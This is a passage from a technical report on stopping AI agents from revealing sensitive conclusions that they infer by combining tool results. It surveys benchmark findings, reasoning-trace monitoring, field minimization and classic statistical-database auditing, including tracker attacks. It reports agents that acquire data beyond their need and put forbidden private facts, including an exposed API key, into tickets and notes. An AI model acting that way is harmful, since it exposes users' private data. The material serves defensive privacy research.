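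The 88.6% comes from cases that all contain a trap, because the developers started from sensitive conclusions and worked backward to tasks whose results would reveal them. It therefore doesn't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. If only one real task in a thousand contained such a trap, a model that leaked at the same rate on those tasks would leak this way in fewer than one task in a thousand overall. The traps may also be unusually easy to fall into. In both cases that the developers describe in detail, one result contains a coded marker and another explains the code, so combining them only requires looking up the marker's meaning.

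### What a reasoning trace shows about timing

Many models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the conclusion appears in the trace, an auditor can read it there and act before the clerk sees anything. TOP-Bench tested this by running four of the models again with reasoning turned on. The conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the traces and 81.4% of the answers.

| Where the conclusion appeared | Pairs of trace and answer | Share |
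|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,855 | 71.4% |
| Trace only | 440 | 11.0% |
| Answer only | 402 | 10.1% |
| Neither | 303 | 7.6% |

An auditor that read every trace perfectly would therefore have had a warning before 2,855 of the 3,257 leaking answers, or about 88%. For the other 402, the conclusion appeared only in the answer. The auditor would also have raised an alarm in 440 cases where the answer turned out to be safe, and if it blocked those answers, it would have denied the clerk harmless information.

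The 402 cases also show why a trace can't establish what a model has inferred. A model does much of its computation without writing it down, so it can reach a conclusion that never appears in the trace. Even when both the trace and the answer are clean, the model may have connected the rides with the clinic without mentioning it in either. If the agent itself is the recipient, the only safe assumption is that it has inferred everything its context allows.

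A trace can also leak information to anyone who can read it, such as a manager with access to the agent's logs. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave a password to users who weren't entitled to it, yet often revealed it in the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3% and 49% of complete replies exposed protected information only in the reasoning, depending on the model. Turning reasoning on cut the leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then leaked in either the answer or the trace. These experiments test whether a model can avoid revealing a secret it already has, which is easier to measure than whether it has inferred one.

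Telling models to keep secrets out of their reasoning has not worked well. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to write placeholders such as "address" in place of personal details still used at least one real detail in 19% to 78% of cases. Models also sometimes confused the reasoning with the answer, so hiding the trace from the user does not fully protect the details. A filter that searches for exact wording can also miss translated text. In the red-teaming study, which included German, French and Italian records, most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes reproduced the records in translation.

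### Disclosures before the answer

By the time the agent writes to the clerk, it may have sent the same information to several other tools. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 2,150 business tasks, each with a table of which tools are allowed to receive which private facts. In a clinic, for example, the registration and prescription tools are allowed to receive a patient's symptom, but the payment tool is not. The researchers recorded what each tool received and compared it with the table.

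Nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing tasks the researchers had written. But when the table forbade sharing a private fact, the agents still put it into support tickets 51% of the time and into handoff notes for other teams 35% of the time. More than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes they wrote contained at least one forbidden fact. One agent dealt with an exposed API key, a password that programs use, and then copied the key into a note for the engineering team.

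This limits what a builder can achieve by removing fields from a tool's input form. If the form has a comments field but no diagnosis field, the agent can write the diagnosis in the comments. Hu and colleagues conclude that an auditor must check the free text too. But their table covers each fact separately, so an auditor using it would allow a ticket containing two permitted facts that together reveal a third.

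Even tool calls that contain only what the tool needs can reveal something about the user to whoever collects them. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 synthetic users and had an agent carry out four tasks for each, in travel, health, shopping and career. They then had language models guess 17 attributes of each user from the tool calls. The models got 17.97% right without any calls, 26.25% with the calls from one task, and 32.77% with the calls from all four tasks linked to the same user.

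The gain over guessing is modest, and the models recovered highly specific identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts. But the rise from one task to four comes from aggregation, which happens outside the conversation that an answer filter protects. Each outside service also needs its own entry in the ledger, because a map service sees only the calls it handles, while a company that relays all of an agent's calls can combine them. The web searches in *MosaicLeaks* create the same kind of exposure.

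### Withholding a field instead of a whole result

The simplest check before the agent reads, withholding whole results, doesn't work in TOP-Bench because every essential result contains both information the task needs and a fragment of the conclusion. If the auditor withheld the ride records, it would also withhold the fares. If it withheld the rate list, the agent could not calculate the $42. Real documents often mix the two in the same way. The auditor therefore has to remove part of a result, stop the agent from combining the results, or filter the answer.

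Cutting within a result means passing on only the fields that the task needs. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. Before the agent talks to an outside party, a separate language model reads the user's request and decides, field by field, which of the user's data is appropriate to share. The agent receives only those fields. For a restaurant booking, it might get a name and a phone number but no medical history.

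The arrangement protects against an outsider who invents a reason for needing more data. In one test, the outsider claimed that aliens had invaded and that the agent must reveal everything to save the Earth. A single question of this type cut an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent's protection of private data from 94% to 45%. The AirGapAgent version protected 97%, because the model that chose the fields never read the outsider's message and the agent had no access to the other fields. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for a missing field, the agent can refer the question to the user.

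Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on tidy profiles with 26 labeled fields, and the model judged each field separately. A cumulative auditor would also have to check each field against the ledger. In the travel claim, it could delete "cancer clinic" from the rate list and leave the address and the 50% rate, which are enough to calculate the payment. An agent that knows the company's rules could still infer that the rides were for medical appointments, but not what kind. This reduces an almost certain inference to a partial one, and the policy must specify whether that is enough.

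Agents can't be relied on to request only the data they need. *PrivacyPeek* includes tests where an agent can request either the fields it needs or the whole record, and the narrow request is always sufficient. Across all 1,182 cases, which also cover unrelated files and out-of-date records, the ten agents acquired data they didn't need between 7% and 52% of the time. Those that completed more tasks generally acquired more. Telling agents to be careful helped only a little, so the data source or the auditor has to enforce the narrow request.

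The same method works on data the agent sends out. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) describe a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. The agent sends the center's full name and address to a weather service that needs only the city. Across 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data. With explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% still did.

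Their software intercepts each call and deletes the unnecessary details or replaces them with something vaguer, so the weather service receives "New York, NY". It measures the improvement with a privacy cost:

cost of a call = sum over sensitive items of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure is 1 for an outside company with no contract and lower for more trusted services. The last factor is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The cancer center's name has a sensitivity of 4, and its street address and postal code have 3 each, so the original call scores 10 and the rewritten one scores 0. On 307 calls, the software reduced the total score by 81% to 92%, and the tools still worked. These reductions count only items the software recognizes, and in one test it found just 43% of direct identifiers such as email addresses.

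The formula adds up the items, so a name and a diagnosis count for no more in the same call than in two unrelated calls. Li and Xu acknowledge this and argue that the effect is limited because a typical call contains only two categories of sensitive data. That is reasonable for a single call, but the formula has no term for the combinations that build up over a month of calls to the same service, which a cumulative auditor is meant to catch.

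### Joining in isolation and filtering the answer

Sometimes the task needs the same field that reveals the secret. In one TOP-Bench case, the agent has to check whether a coded marker in a document and a record of account sessions belong to the same support workflow. To compare them, the agent relies on the session record's explanation of the marker. That explanation also gives the agent everything it needs to reach the sensitive conclusion, but removing it would probably keep the agent from completing the task.

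The builder can instead have a separate component compare the two records and report only whether they match. The component might be an ordinary program or a language model with no tools or memory, like the one FIDES uses to answer questions about restricted data. For the travel claim, a short program could read the fares and the rates and return $42 without showing the agent the rate list. This is the only one of the three methods that lets the task use both halves of the inference while keeping them from the agent, but someone has to know in advance which steps to isolate. The TOP-Bench experiments did not test this method, so they don't show how many of the benchmark's tasks could still be completed this way.

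The separate component's output is also a release, so it belongs on the ledger. Suppose the claim lists the four fares, which total $84, next to the payment of $42. The clerk can see that the company paid half, which it does only for medical appointments, and can infer the purpose of the rides. If the ledger shows that the clerk already has the fares for these rides, the auditor can combine these rides with the rest of the claim and send one total for the month.

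Filtering the answer requires the least foresight and usually interferes little with the task, since the user rarely asked for the sensitive conclusion. The filter has to recognize that conclusion in any wording, and it has to check the ledger, because an innocent-looking answer may be the last fragment the clerk was missing. Filtering also leaves the secret in the agent's context, so it can still come out later. *PrivacyPeek* tested this risk by switching off the agents' tools after each task and asking a question aimed at the sensitive fact. The agents disclosed it in 17% to 58% of cases.

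Some developers try to make the model do its own filtering. TOP-Bench's developers tested three sets of privacy instructions, which hardly helped when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, telling the model to report only what the task required reduced leakage the most, from 81.4% to 69.8%, but completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. Telling it to follow privacy laws and policies reduced leakage to 73.3% and raised completion to 99.0%.

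They also trained Qwen3-32B using TOP-Align. The model first learned from 1,500 examples of safe and useful answers, then from 1,800 pairs in which one answer was safe and the other leaked, gave unnecessary detail or refused a task it could have done safely. On 500 new cases, training reduced leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%, while completion dropped only from 98.8% to 97.4%. The untrained model had leaked in 88.7% of the original cases, so the new ones were easier and the 64.8% can't be compared directly with the 69.8% from instructions. The trained model still gave the conclusion away in about two cases out of three, far too often for an auditor to rely on the model to protect the information.

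The agent's memory needs its own check, whichever method the builder chooses. If the agent saves a note that the Grove Street rides are for cancer treatment, it can read that conclusion next month without opening the ride records or the rate list. A retrieval-side check that looks only for those two sources would miss it. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that deletes or revokes what an agent has already written to memory, so the safest time to stop the note is before the agent saves it.

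## Calculating what a set of numerical answers reveals

Wherever the check runs, the auditor has to work out whether the next item, combined with those already in the ledger, would reveal a protected fact. When the items are totals or similar statistics from one table, the auditor can often determine this exactly with school algebra. The amount of computation depends on which statistics the agent may ask for and which values the table can hold.

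### Sums

Suppose a table holds three salaries, d1, d2 and d3, in thousands of dollars, and an agent may ask only for the total of two salaries at a time. The agent asks for all three possible totals. The auditor writes each query as a row, with a 1 for each person whose salary is in the total and a 0 for everyone else.

| Query | d1 | d2 | d3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 + d2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
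| d2 + d3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| d1 + d3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 110 |

No group here contains another, so the subtraction from the earlier payroll example doesn't isolate one person's salary. But adding the first and third rows and subtracting the second gives 2, 0, 0. The same steps on the answers give 90 + 110 − 100 = 100, so d1 is 50. The other two salaries are then 40 and 60.

Because a recipient can add and subtract rows in endless ways, the auditor keeps the rows in a simplified form instead of trying every combination. Each simplified row begins with a person who appears in no other row. After two queries, the simplified rows are 1, 0, −1 and 0, 1, 1. If any combination could isolate a person, one of these rows would already contain that person alone. Neither does, so both answers are safe. When the third query arrives, the auditor subtracts the first simplified row from it and gets 0, 0, 2,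 which is d3 alone, so it refuses the query.

Chin and Özsoyoğlu published this method in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (1982) and called their system Audit Expert. According to Adam and Wortmann, it takes at most on the order of L² steps to process a new query, where L is the number of people in the table. That is roughly 144 steps for a team of twelve and 100 million for a company of 10,000, which a modern computer can do in well under a second. For a million people it is roughly a trillion steps, and the auditor may have to store about a trillion numbers for each recipient.

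The algebra also limits how much the auditor can release. For a team of twelve, it can release at most eleven salary totals that cannot be calculated from one another, because a twelfth would determine every salary. Once the agent has eleven such totals, the auditor can still answer any query whose result the agent could calculate from them, but must refuse all others.

The auditor can easily account for background knowledge that it knows the recipient has. If the recipient is the first employee and knows their own salary, the auditor enters the row 1, 0, 0 before the first query and looks for any other row that isolates a person. It would then refuse d1 + d2 immediately.

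### An ordinary report that reveals everything

*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) gives an example in which nobody sets out to isolate anyone. Nine people have contributed to political campaigns, and a report gives their total contributions by industry, party, region, and how much favor the administration showed them. Each of the four breakdowns has three categories of three donors, so the report contains twelve totals. Together, these totals determine all nine contributions, including the first donor's $60,000.

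An agent preparing a routine summary could easily ask for all twelve of these totals. If it requested them in the order listed, Audit Expert would release the first ten, because the breakdowns by industry, party and favor are safe to release together with the total for the Northeast. It would then refuse the totals for the West and the South, because adding either one would reveal all nine contributions.

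The ten released totals still reveal a lot about individual contributions. Anyone who knew one contribution could use the totals to calculate the rest, and no contribution can be negative. A recipient can therefore work out that the first donor gave between $36,000 and $63,000, and that the eighth, who actually gave $360,000, gave between $354,000 and $408,000. Audit Expert tests only for exact disclosure, so it would allow the release of these totals. Adam and Wortmann rate its robustness as very low, partly because it releases statistics on groups of only a few people.

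To enforce a limit on estimation, the auditor can solve linear programs, which are problems of finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear equations and limits. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* models the problem this way and describes existing auditors as requiring too much computation to solve it. The direct approach needs two linear programs per person, one for the lowest possible value and one for the highest, so a table of 10,000 employees would require 20,000 before each answer. Because the result depends on the answers, a refusal can also reveal information.

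To solve the equations in an attack on sums, the recipient has to know exactly who is in each group. Adam and Wortmann, following Denning, considered this rare in practice. A company's own agent is much more likely to have this knowledge, because it can often look up a department's members in the staff directory.

### Making the check cheaper

The check is faster if the agent may ask only for ranges. Suppose the table lists employees by age and every query asks for the total salary of everyone between two ages. Each answer is the difference between two running totals, one up to the end of the range and one up to just before its start. The auditor can treat each answer as a link between those two points on the list. The agent can work out someone's salary when a chain of links connects the point just before that person to the point just after. Adam and Wortmann report that checking a new range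 query takes a number of steps proportional to L, instead of L², if there have been fewer than L queries.

Another option is to fix in advance which queries the agent may make. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* reports that Audit Expert needs much less time and storage in this static mode, and can then handle large databases. This would suit an agent that produces the same reports every month, but not one that decides what to ask as it goes along.

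### Largest values

A different rule applies when the agent may ask for the highest salary in a group. Suppose the answers are max(d1, d2) = 9 and max(d1, d3) = 4. The second answer means that d1 is at most 4, so d2 must be 9. But d1, d3 or both could be 4, so the answers don't determine either value.

*Auditing Boolean Attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2000) gives the general rule, and Shmatikov explains it in the lecture slides on query auditing. The auditor gives each person a ceiling, the smallest answer to any query that included them. In the example, the ceilings are 4 for d1, 9 for d2 and 4 for d3. An answer reveals someone's value if that person is the only member of the group whose ceiling equals the answer. In the first group, only d2 has a ceiling of 9, so the answer reveals d2's value. In the second group, d1 and d3 both have a ceiling of 4, so the answer reveals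 neither value.

This check is quick, but it depends on the answers as well as the groups. If the second answer had been 9 instead of 4, all three ceilings would be 9 and the recipient could not have determined any value. Unlike Audit Expert, the auditor therefore has to look at the true answer before deciding whether to release it.

### Values that can only be zero or one

Audit Expert assumes that a value can be any number at all. Many protected facts are yes-or-no facts, such as whether an employee is on medical leave, which a table stores as one or zero. Shmatikov uses this example to show how much difference it makes:

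x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

The last two equations mean that x and y are equal, so the first means that w = 1 − 2x. If the values can be any numbers, there are infinitely many solutions, such as x = y = 0.3, z = 0.7 and w = 0.4. Audit Expert would release all three answers. But if the values can only be zero or one, x can't be one, because w would then be −1. So x and y are zero, z and w are one, and the recipient knows who is on leave.

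A single count can reveal yes-or-no facts. If a group has two people and the count of those on leave is two, both are on leave. Any count could be zero or include the whole group, so no query about such facts is safe for every possible table. An auditor that decides before looking at the data, and refuses every query that might reveal something, would therefore never answer.

Salaries can cause the same problem. If a company has only three pay grades, at $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, then a total of $120,000 for two people reveals both salaries. Audit Expert would release that total. It is always right when it labels a query unsafe, but its "safe" label is reliable only if the recipient knows nothing about the range of possible values.

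### Why the exact check can become too hard

When every value is zero or one, the auditor has to determine whether any person's value is the same in every solution that fits the answers. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method is guaranteed to find one reasonably quickly as the problem grows. A coNP-complete problem instead requires showing that no solution exists.

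Suppose an agent has asked how many people are on leave in each of many groups of four, and every answer was one. Uma is in every group. Uma may be the only one on leave, but if she isn't on leave, exactly one of the other three people in each group must be. The answers reveal that Uma is on leave only if no arrangement satisfies this condition for all the groups at once. Deciding whether such an arrangement exists is an NP-complete problem called one-in-three satisfiability. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) also uses this problem in its short proof of the hardness result. Having the true table doesn't solve the problem for the auditor, because the table shows one arrangement that fits the answers and the auditor needs to know whether another exists.

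Jonsson and Krokhin extend the analysis to other statistics. In this table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| What the agent may ask for | Possible values | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Any number | Fast |
| Sums, counts or averages | Zero or one | coNP-complete |
| Largest values only, or smallest values only | Any finite set of numbers | Fast |
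| Both largest and smallest values | Zero or one | coNP-complete |
| Medians | Zero or one | coNP-complete |

Allowing one more kind of question can therefore turn an easy check into a hard one. Checking for partial disclosure can also be harder than checking whether a value has been fully determined. Jonsson and Krokhin prove that, when there are three possible values, for some types of query it is easy to check whether a value has been determined but coNP-complete to check whether one of the three possibilities has been ruled out. The queries in their proof are artificial, so this doesn't show that ordinary payroll questions behave the same way.

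These results describe the worst case. For 20 people there are about a million combinations of zeros and ones, and a computer can try them all. For 40 people there are about a trillion. Programs designed for such problems are often much faster than trying every combination, but the auditor can't be sure the next query will be easy to check. A running system therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out. Refusing to answer is the safer default because releasing an unchecked answer risks a leak. However, this may block harmless queries, and an agent that asks complicated questions will be refused often.

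The alternative is a test that needs less computation but sometimes refuses safe queries. In one that Shmatikov describes, from Kleinberg and colleagues, the auditor looks for a partner for each person, someone with the opposite value who has been in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so the recipient can't tell which of them is on leave. If everyone has a partner, nobody's value is revealed. But the test would refuse the second of two queries with the answers x + y = 1 and y + z = 1, because no two of the three people have been in the same queries. Those answers are safe, since either y alone is on leave or x and z both are.

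The order of the queries affects which ones the auditor can answer. For example, once it has given the total for twelve people, it can't give the total for eleven of them, and vice versa. An administrator might want to choose which queries to answer so that the agent gets as much harmless information as possible. Adam and Wortmann report that Chin and Özsoyoğlu proved this problem to be NP-complete even for ordinary sums, so Audit Expert answers each query that is safe when it arrives.

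### Minimum group sizes and trackers

Because exact auditing can take a lot of computation, many systems have relied on simpler rules. The most common is a minimum group size. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) show in *The Tracker* why a maximum group size is also needed. In their example, a college has twelve employees, and Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor. All salaries total $194,000, and the salaries of everyone except Dodd total $179,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. To block this, a system that refuses groups smaller than k must also refuse groups larger than n − k, where n is the number of people in the table.

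With k set to two, the college would answer queries about groups of two to ten. But someone can ask for the total pay of all five women ($90,000) and of the four who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference is again $15,000. The group of four is called an individual tracker, because it helps the questioner track down one person. The two payroll totals at the start of this report work the same way.

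A general tracker works for everyone in the table. It is any group T whose size lies between 2k and n − 2k. To find the total for a forbidden group C, the questioner calculates:

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T)

"C or T" means everyone who is in either group. The formula works because the first two totals count the members of C twice and everyone else once, and the last two count everyone once. At the college, T can be the seven men. The men plus Dodd earn $119,000, the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000, and the whole staff earns $194,000. Dodd's salary is therefore $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. Subtracting the men's $104,000 from the $119,000 would have been enough here, but the longer formula works even if the questioner doesn't know whether the target belongs to T.

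Raising the minimum group size, k, doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist as long as k is no more than a quarter of the table. For larger k, Denning and colleagues use a double tracker, a pair of overlapping groups that can work for k up to a third of the table. With k set to four, the college would answer only queries about groups of four to eight, a limit strict enough to rule out most useful statistics. A double tracker would still reveal that Dodd contributed $50 to political campaigns.

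Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite work by Schlörer showing that often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers, if the values in each category are equally common. In a medical database, ten or fewer characteristics identified 98 of 100 randomly chosen records, so someone who knew ten facts about a patient could find an individual tracker, where one existed, within 1,024 queries. Sending that many queries might once have taken a person days, but an agent can do it with no noticeable effort. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, still list trackers among the main problems with restricting queries, along with collusion and the burden of keeping track of past queries.

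An exact auditor stops a tracker without having to recognize it. Once the auditor has recorded an answer for the men's total, it refuses a query for the total of the men plus Dodd, because subtracting one total from the other would reveal Dodd's value.

### Limits on overlap

Since most attacks rely on groups that share many members, another simple rule limits how much any two queries may overlap. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied the case where every query covers exactly k people and no two queries share more than r. If the questioner already knows l of the values, determining another one takes at least this many queries:

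1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

To isolate one unknown value, the questioner has to cancel out every other unknown value, which is possible only if each of them appears in at least two queries. The first query covers k people, and each later query can cover at most r of them again.

Suppose each total covers ten people, no two totals share more than one person, and the questioner knows nothing beforehand. The bound is ten queries, so the system can safely answer nine. If two totals may share up to three people, the bound falls to four queries, and the system can safely answer three. If they may share up to nine, only the first answer is certain to be safe, and an auditor that relies on this guarantee would then have to stop answering the questioner for good.

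Real attacks may need more queries than the minimum, but not many more. Dobkin and colleagues show that when any two queries share at most one person, 2k − 1 queries of k people each are enough to reveal one person's value. For groups of three, that means five queries about seven people. The questioner arranges six people in two rows of three and asks for each row's total. The other three queries each ask for the total of one column of two people plus the seventh person. Adding these three totals and subtracting the two row totals leaves three times the seventh person's value. The attack on the three salaries of 50, 40 and 60 uses the same method with groups of two.

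In a small table, the overlap limit can completely prevent exact disclosure. If each query covers ten people and any two queries share at most one person, Dobkin and colleagues' results imply that no sequence of queries can determine a value in a table of fewer than 55 people. But with 54 people, the system could never answer more than 31 queries, no matter how many recipients needed different ones. This is because 54 people form only 1,431 pairs, each query uses 45 of them, and no pair may appear in two queries.

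The rule also blocks many harmless questions. Adam and Wortmann point out that it prevents a hospital from releasing statistics on all its patients and also on those who receive a particular treatment, because the second group is part of the first. Similarly, a company couldn't release both the total pay of a department and the total pay of the women in it, which it would need for a pay gap report. An exact auditor would normally allow both totals if the department has at least two women and at least two men.

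### What carries over to agents

Exact auditing works for an agent that queries a fixed table through a narrow interface, such as a single payroll tool that accepts a list of employees and returns their total pay. The auditor then knows which people each answer covers, and the agent can combine the answers only by arithmetic that the auditor can do first. The old attacks still matter here. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), which concerns database interfaces built on language models, lists differencing averages among the attacks to defend against. An average reveals as much as a sum if the recipient knows how many people it covers, so the auditor can represent it with the same row of zeros and ones. Another attack on the list hides the important queries among many harmless ones. This may distract a monitor that looks for suspicious behavior, but it doesn't affect Audit Expert, which checks each query against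 all the earlier ones.

The interface must limit the kinds of queries the agent can make, however. If the agent can write its own database queries, it can ask for a list of employees in order of salary, or whether two people together earn more than $150,000. Neither answer is a sum, so Audit Expert can't represent it as a row in its matrix.

Tables can also change between queries. Suppose a team's total pay is $960,000 in March and $966,000 in April, and the agent knows that only one member got a raise. The agent can then work out that the raise was $6,000. An auditor that treats the new salary as a new unknown would find that the two totals reveal the difference between the old and new salaries, but neither salary by itself. It would therefore release the April total unless the policy also protected raises.

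*FactGate* (2026), a data gateway for agents, keeps a cumulative ledger that its developers trace to this research on statistical databases. It checks whether another permitted release would stay within a limit that covers all the agent's queries, including retries and rewritten versions. But the limit applies to a declared set of facts that the answers may settle, and FactGate doesn't use algebra, as a statistical auditor would, to calculate what someone could infer from those facts.

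*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, September 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that the analogy between agents and databases holds in principle, but that the mechanisms of query auditing do not transfer directly to agents that use many tools. Researchers designed query auditing for statistical queries on a fixed dataset, whereas an agent collects different kinds of material from changing sources and combines it by reasoning in natural language.

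The argument is persuasive because exact auditing depends on knowing every way the recipient could combine the answers. For sums, the combining function that Tallam describes can only add, subtract and multiply by fixed numbers, so the auditor can cover every combination with one set of simplified rows. A language model that reads an email saying "the raise puts Priya level with Tom" can use Tom's salary from another file to work out Priya's. An auditor could write that inference as an equation too, but only after something had read the email, recognized it as a statement about pay and identified the right Priya.

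Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for controlling what agents may do. One is a limit on what an agent can learn by combining sources within a task. They compare ten families of existing mechanisms and find this requirement the least satisfied, since none of the ten calculates or enforces such a limit. They think meeting it will take a new kind of reasoning about whole sequences of steps, not just improvements to existing mechanisms.

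## Refusing a query without revealing the secret

A recipient who knows an auditor's rules can sometimes learn a protected fact from a refusal. In an example Shmatikov takes from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, an agent asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15. It then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

The agent can work out the answer the auditor is withholding. If the largest number were 6, the three could be 6, 5 and 4 or 6, 6 and 3, so the agent couldn't be certain of any of them. The same is true of any largest number above 5, so the auditor would have released any such answer. The largest can't be less than 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. It must therefore be 5, so the agent learns that all three numbers are 5, just as it would have from the answer.

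A refusal can also reveal a secret when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, put here in dollars, three employees have bonuses between zero and $100,000, and the policy forbids narrowing any bonus to a range of $1,000. The agent asks for the total of the first two bonuses, and the auditor refuses. Only a very low or very high total would break the policy, so both bonuses are at most $1,000 or both are at least $99,000. The agent then asks for the total of the second and third bonuses and gets $50,000. The second bonus therefore can't be $99,000 or more, so the first two are at most $1,000 each and the third is between $49,000 and $50,000.

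The auditor released the $50,000 because it had ignored its own refusal. With the refusal left out, the second and third bonuses could each have been anything up to $50,000. Recording refusals in the ledger would have prevented this mistake, but not the leak in the three fives example, where the refusal alone revealed everything.

Kenthapadi (2006) reports in a Stanford thesis that an attacker could use some of the earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. The test for largest values in the previous section shows how, because it looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. Suppose a company has 400 employees with 400 different salaries, and an agent sorts them into groups of four. It asks for the highest salary in one group and gets $90,000, then asks again with one person left out. If that person earns the $90,000, the new answer would be lower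 and would reveal their salary, so the auditor refuses, and the agent can infer the salary from the refusal. If the auditor answers, the agent leaves out a second person. The top earner will be one of these two people in about half of the 100 groups, so the agent can expect to learn about 50 salaries.

### Deciding without the new answer

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to prevent this. The auditor may base its decision on the past queries, the answers to them and the new query, but not on the new answer:

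decision = f(past queries, past answers, new query)

An auditor is called simulatable if a second program, the simulator, could make the same decisions without access to the table. A recipient could run the simulator to predict every refusal. The journal version, *Denials leak information*, appeared in 2013.

A simulatable auditor makes the same decision about the next query for every table that fits the answers so far, so a refusal rules out none of these tables and reveals nothing. An ordinary auditor would refuse the query for some of them and answer it for others, so its refusal rules some out.

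Audit Expert, the method for sums described earlier, already meets this standard if the values can be any number. It uses only the list of people each total covers, which the recipient also knows. An agent could therefore do the same row operations and predict a refusal before asking.

When queries ask for the largest value, the auditor has to check every answer that is consistent with the past ones and refuse if any of them would reveal a value. Suppose it has already answered that the highest of three salaries, d1, d2 and d3, is $90,000, and the agent asks for the higher of d1 and d2. An answer of $90,000 would be safe, but a lower one would reveal that d3 is $90,000, so the auditor must refuse whatever the true answer is. If the agent instead asks for the highest of d1, d4 and d5, the auditor can answer, because no possible answer would reveal anyone's salary. An answer above $90,000 could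 be either d4 or d5, and a lower one would mean that d2 or d3 is $90,000, without showing which.

There are infinitely many possible answers, but the test only compares them with earlier answers. The auditor therefore needs to try each earlier answer, one number in each gap between them, one above the highest and one below the lowest. After 20 different answers, that is at most 41 trials.

### Partial disclosure

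Simulatable auditing doesn't work well when the policy forbids close estimates. In the bonus example, the total of two bonuses might be less than $1,000, so a simulatable auditor would always refuse that query. It would also refuse the total for 10,000 employees, because that total could in principle be zero, which would reveal every bonus. No real company has bonuses like that, but the auditor would still refuse every query because of the possibility.

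Kenthapadi and colleagues addressed this by defining disclosure in terms of probability. They compare the chance that a value lies in a small range before any queries with the chance after the answers, and require the two to stay close. For example, an agent might initially assign a 10% chance to Dana's bonus being between $20,000 and $25,000. The policy could require that chance to stay between 8% and 12.5%, with similar limits for other ranges and employees. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that a simulatable auditor can handle sums under this definition.

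One way to run such a test is to generate many random tables that fit the past answers, work out what the new query would return for each, and refuse if too many of those answers would shift the probabilities too far. The auditor doesn't use the true table. Random tables of 10,000 bonuses would almost never total zero, so the auditor could release the company-wide total.

This is less certain, because a rare table could still produce a revealing answer. The limits also depend on the starting 10%, which is wrong if the agent has already read an email that described Dana's bonus as "a bit over twenty".

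### The cost in harmless answers

A simulatable auditor refuses many queries that would have done no harm. After releasing the sum of the three numbers, 15, it must refuse to give the largest, even if the numbers are 2, 4 and 9. In the example with three salaries, an auditor that looked at the answer would refuse to give the higher of d1 and d2 only when d3 was the highest of the three. If the salaries are different and in random order, that auditor would answer two times out of three, while a simulatable auditor would never answer.

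The loss can be small for sums. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an auditor can answer sum queries on large databases with few refusals. This fits the earlier limit of 9,999 independent totals for a company of 10,000. However, an exact auditor of sums never needed to see the new answer, so making it simulatable adds no refusals. The finding therefore doesn't show how much is lost with largest values, where the auditor did use the new answer and has to stop. They also developed efficient auditors for largest values, and for largest and smallest values together, under both exact and partial disclosure.

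The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) instead calculates everything the recipient could learn from each refusal and uses this, along with past answers, to check the next query. It can handle sums, largest and smallest values and deviations in the same session by solving a series of optimization problems. In the bonus example, this kind of auditor would have recorded that the first two bonuses were either both very low or both very high, and then calculated that a total of $50,000 for the second and third would reveal all three.

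This approach could avoid some false blocks, since a refusal may reveal a little as long as the auditor keeps count. But the auditor has to calculate what a refusal would reveal before it refuses. With the three fives, calculating this afterward is too late, because the agent has already learned from the refusal. The auditor has to refuse for some other tables as well, so that a refusal leaves several possibilities, and those extra refusals are also false blocks.

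### Databases of facts

Many protected facts are statements, such as "Maria has cancer", rather than numbers. Controlled query evaluation protects them in databases that store facts as sentences of logic and answer queries with yes or no. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) credits Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet with introducing the framework in 1983. Biskup and Bonatti brought its main variants together in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (2002).

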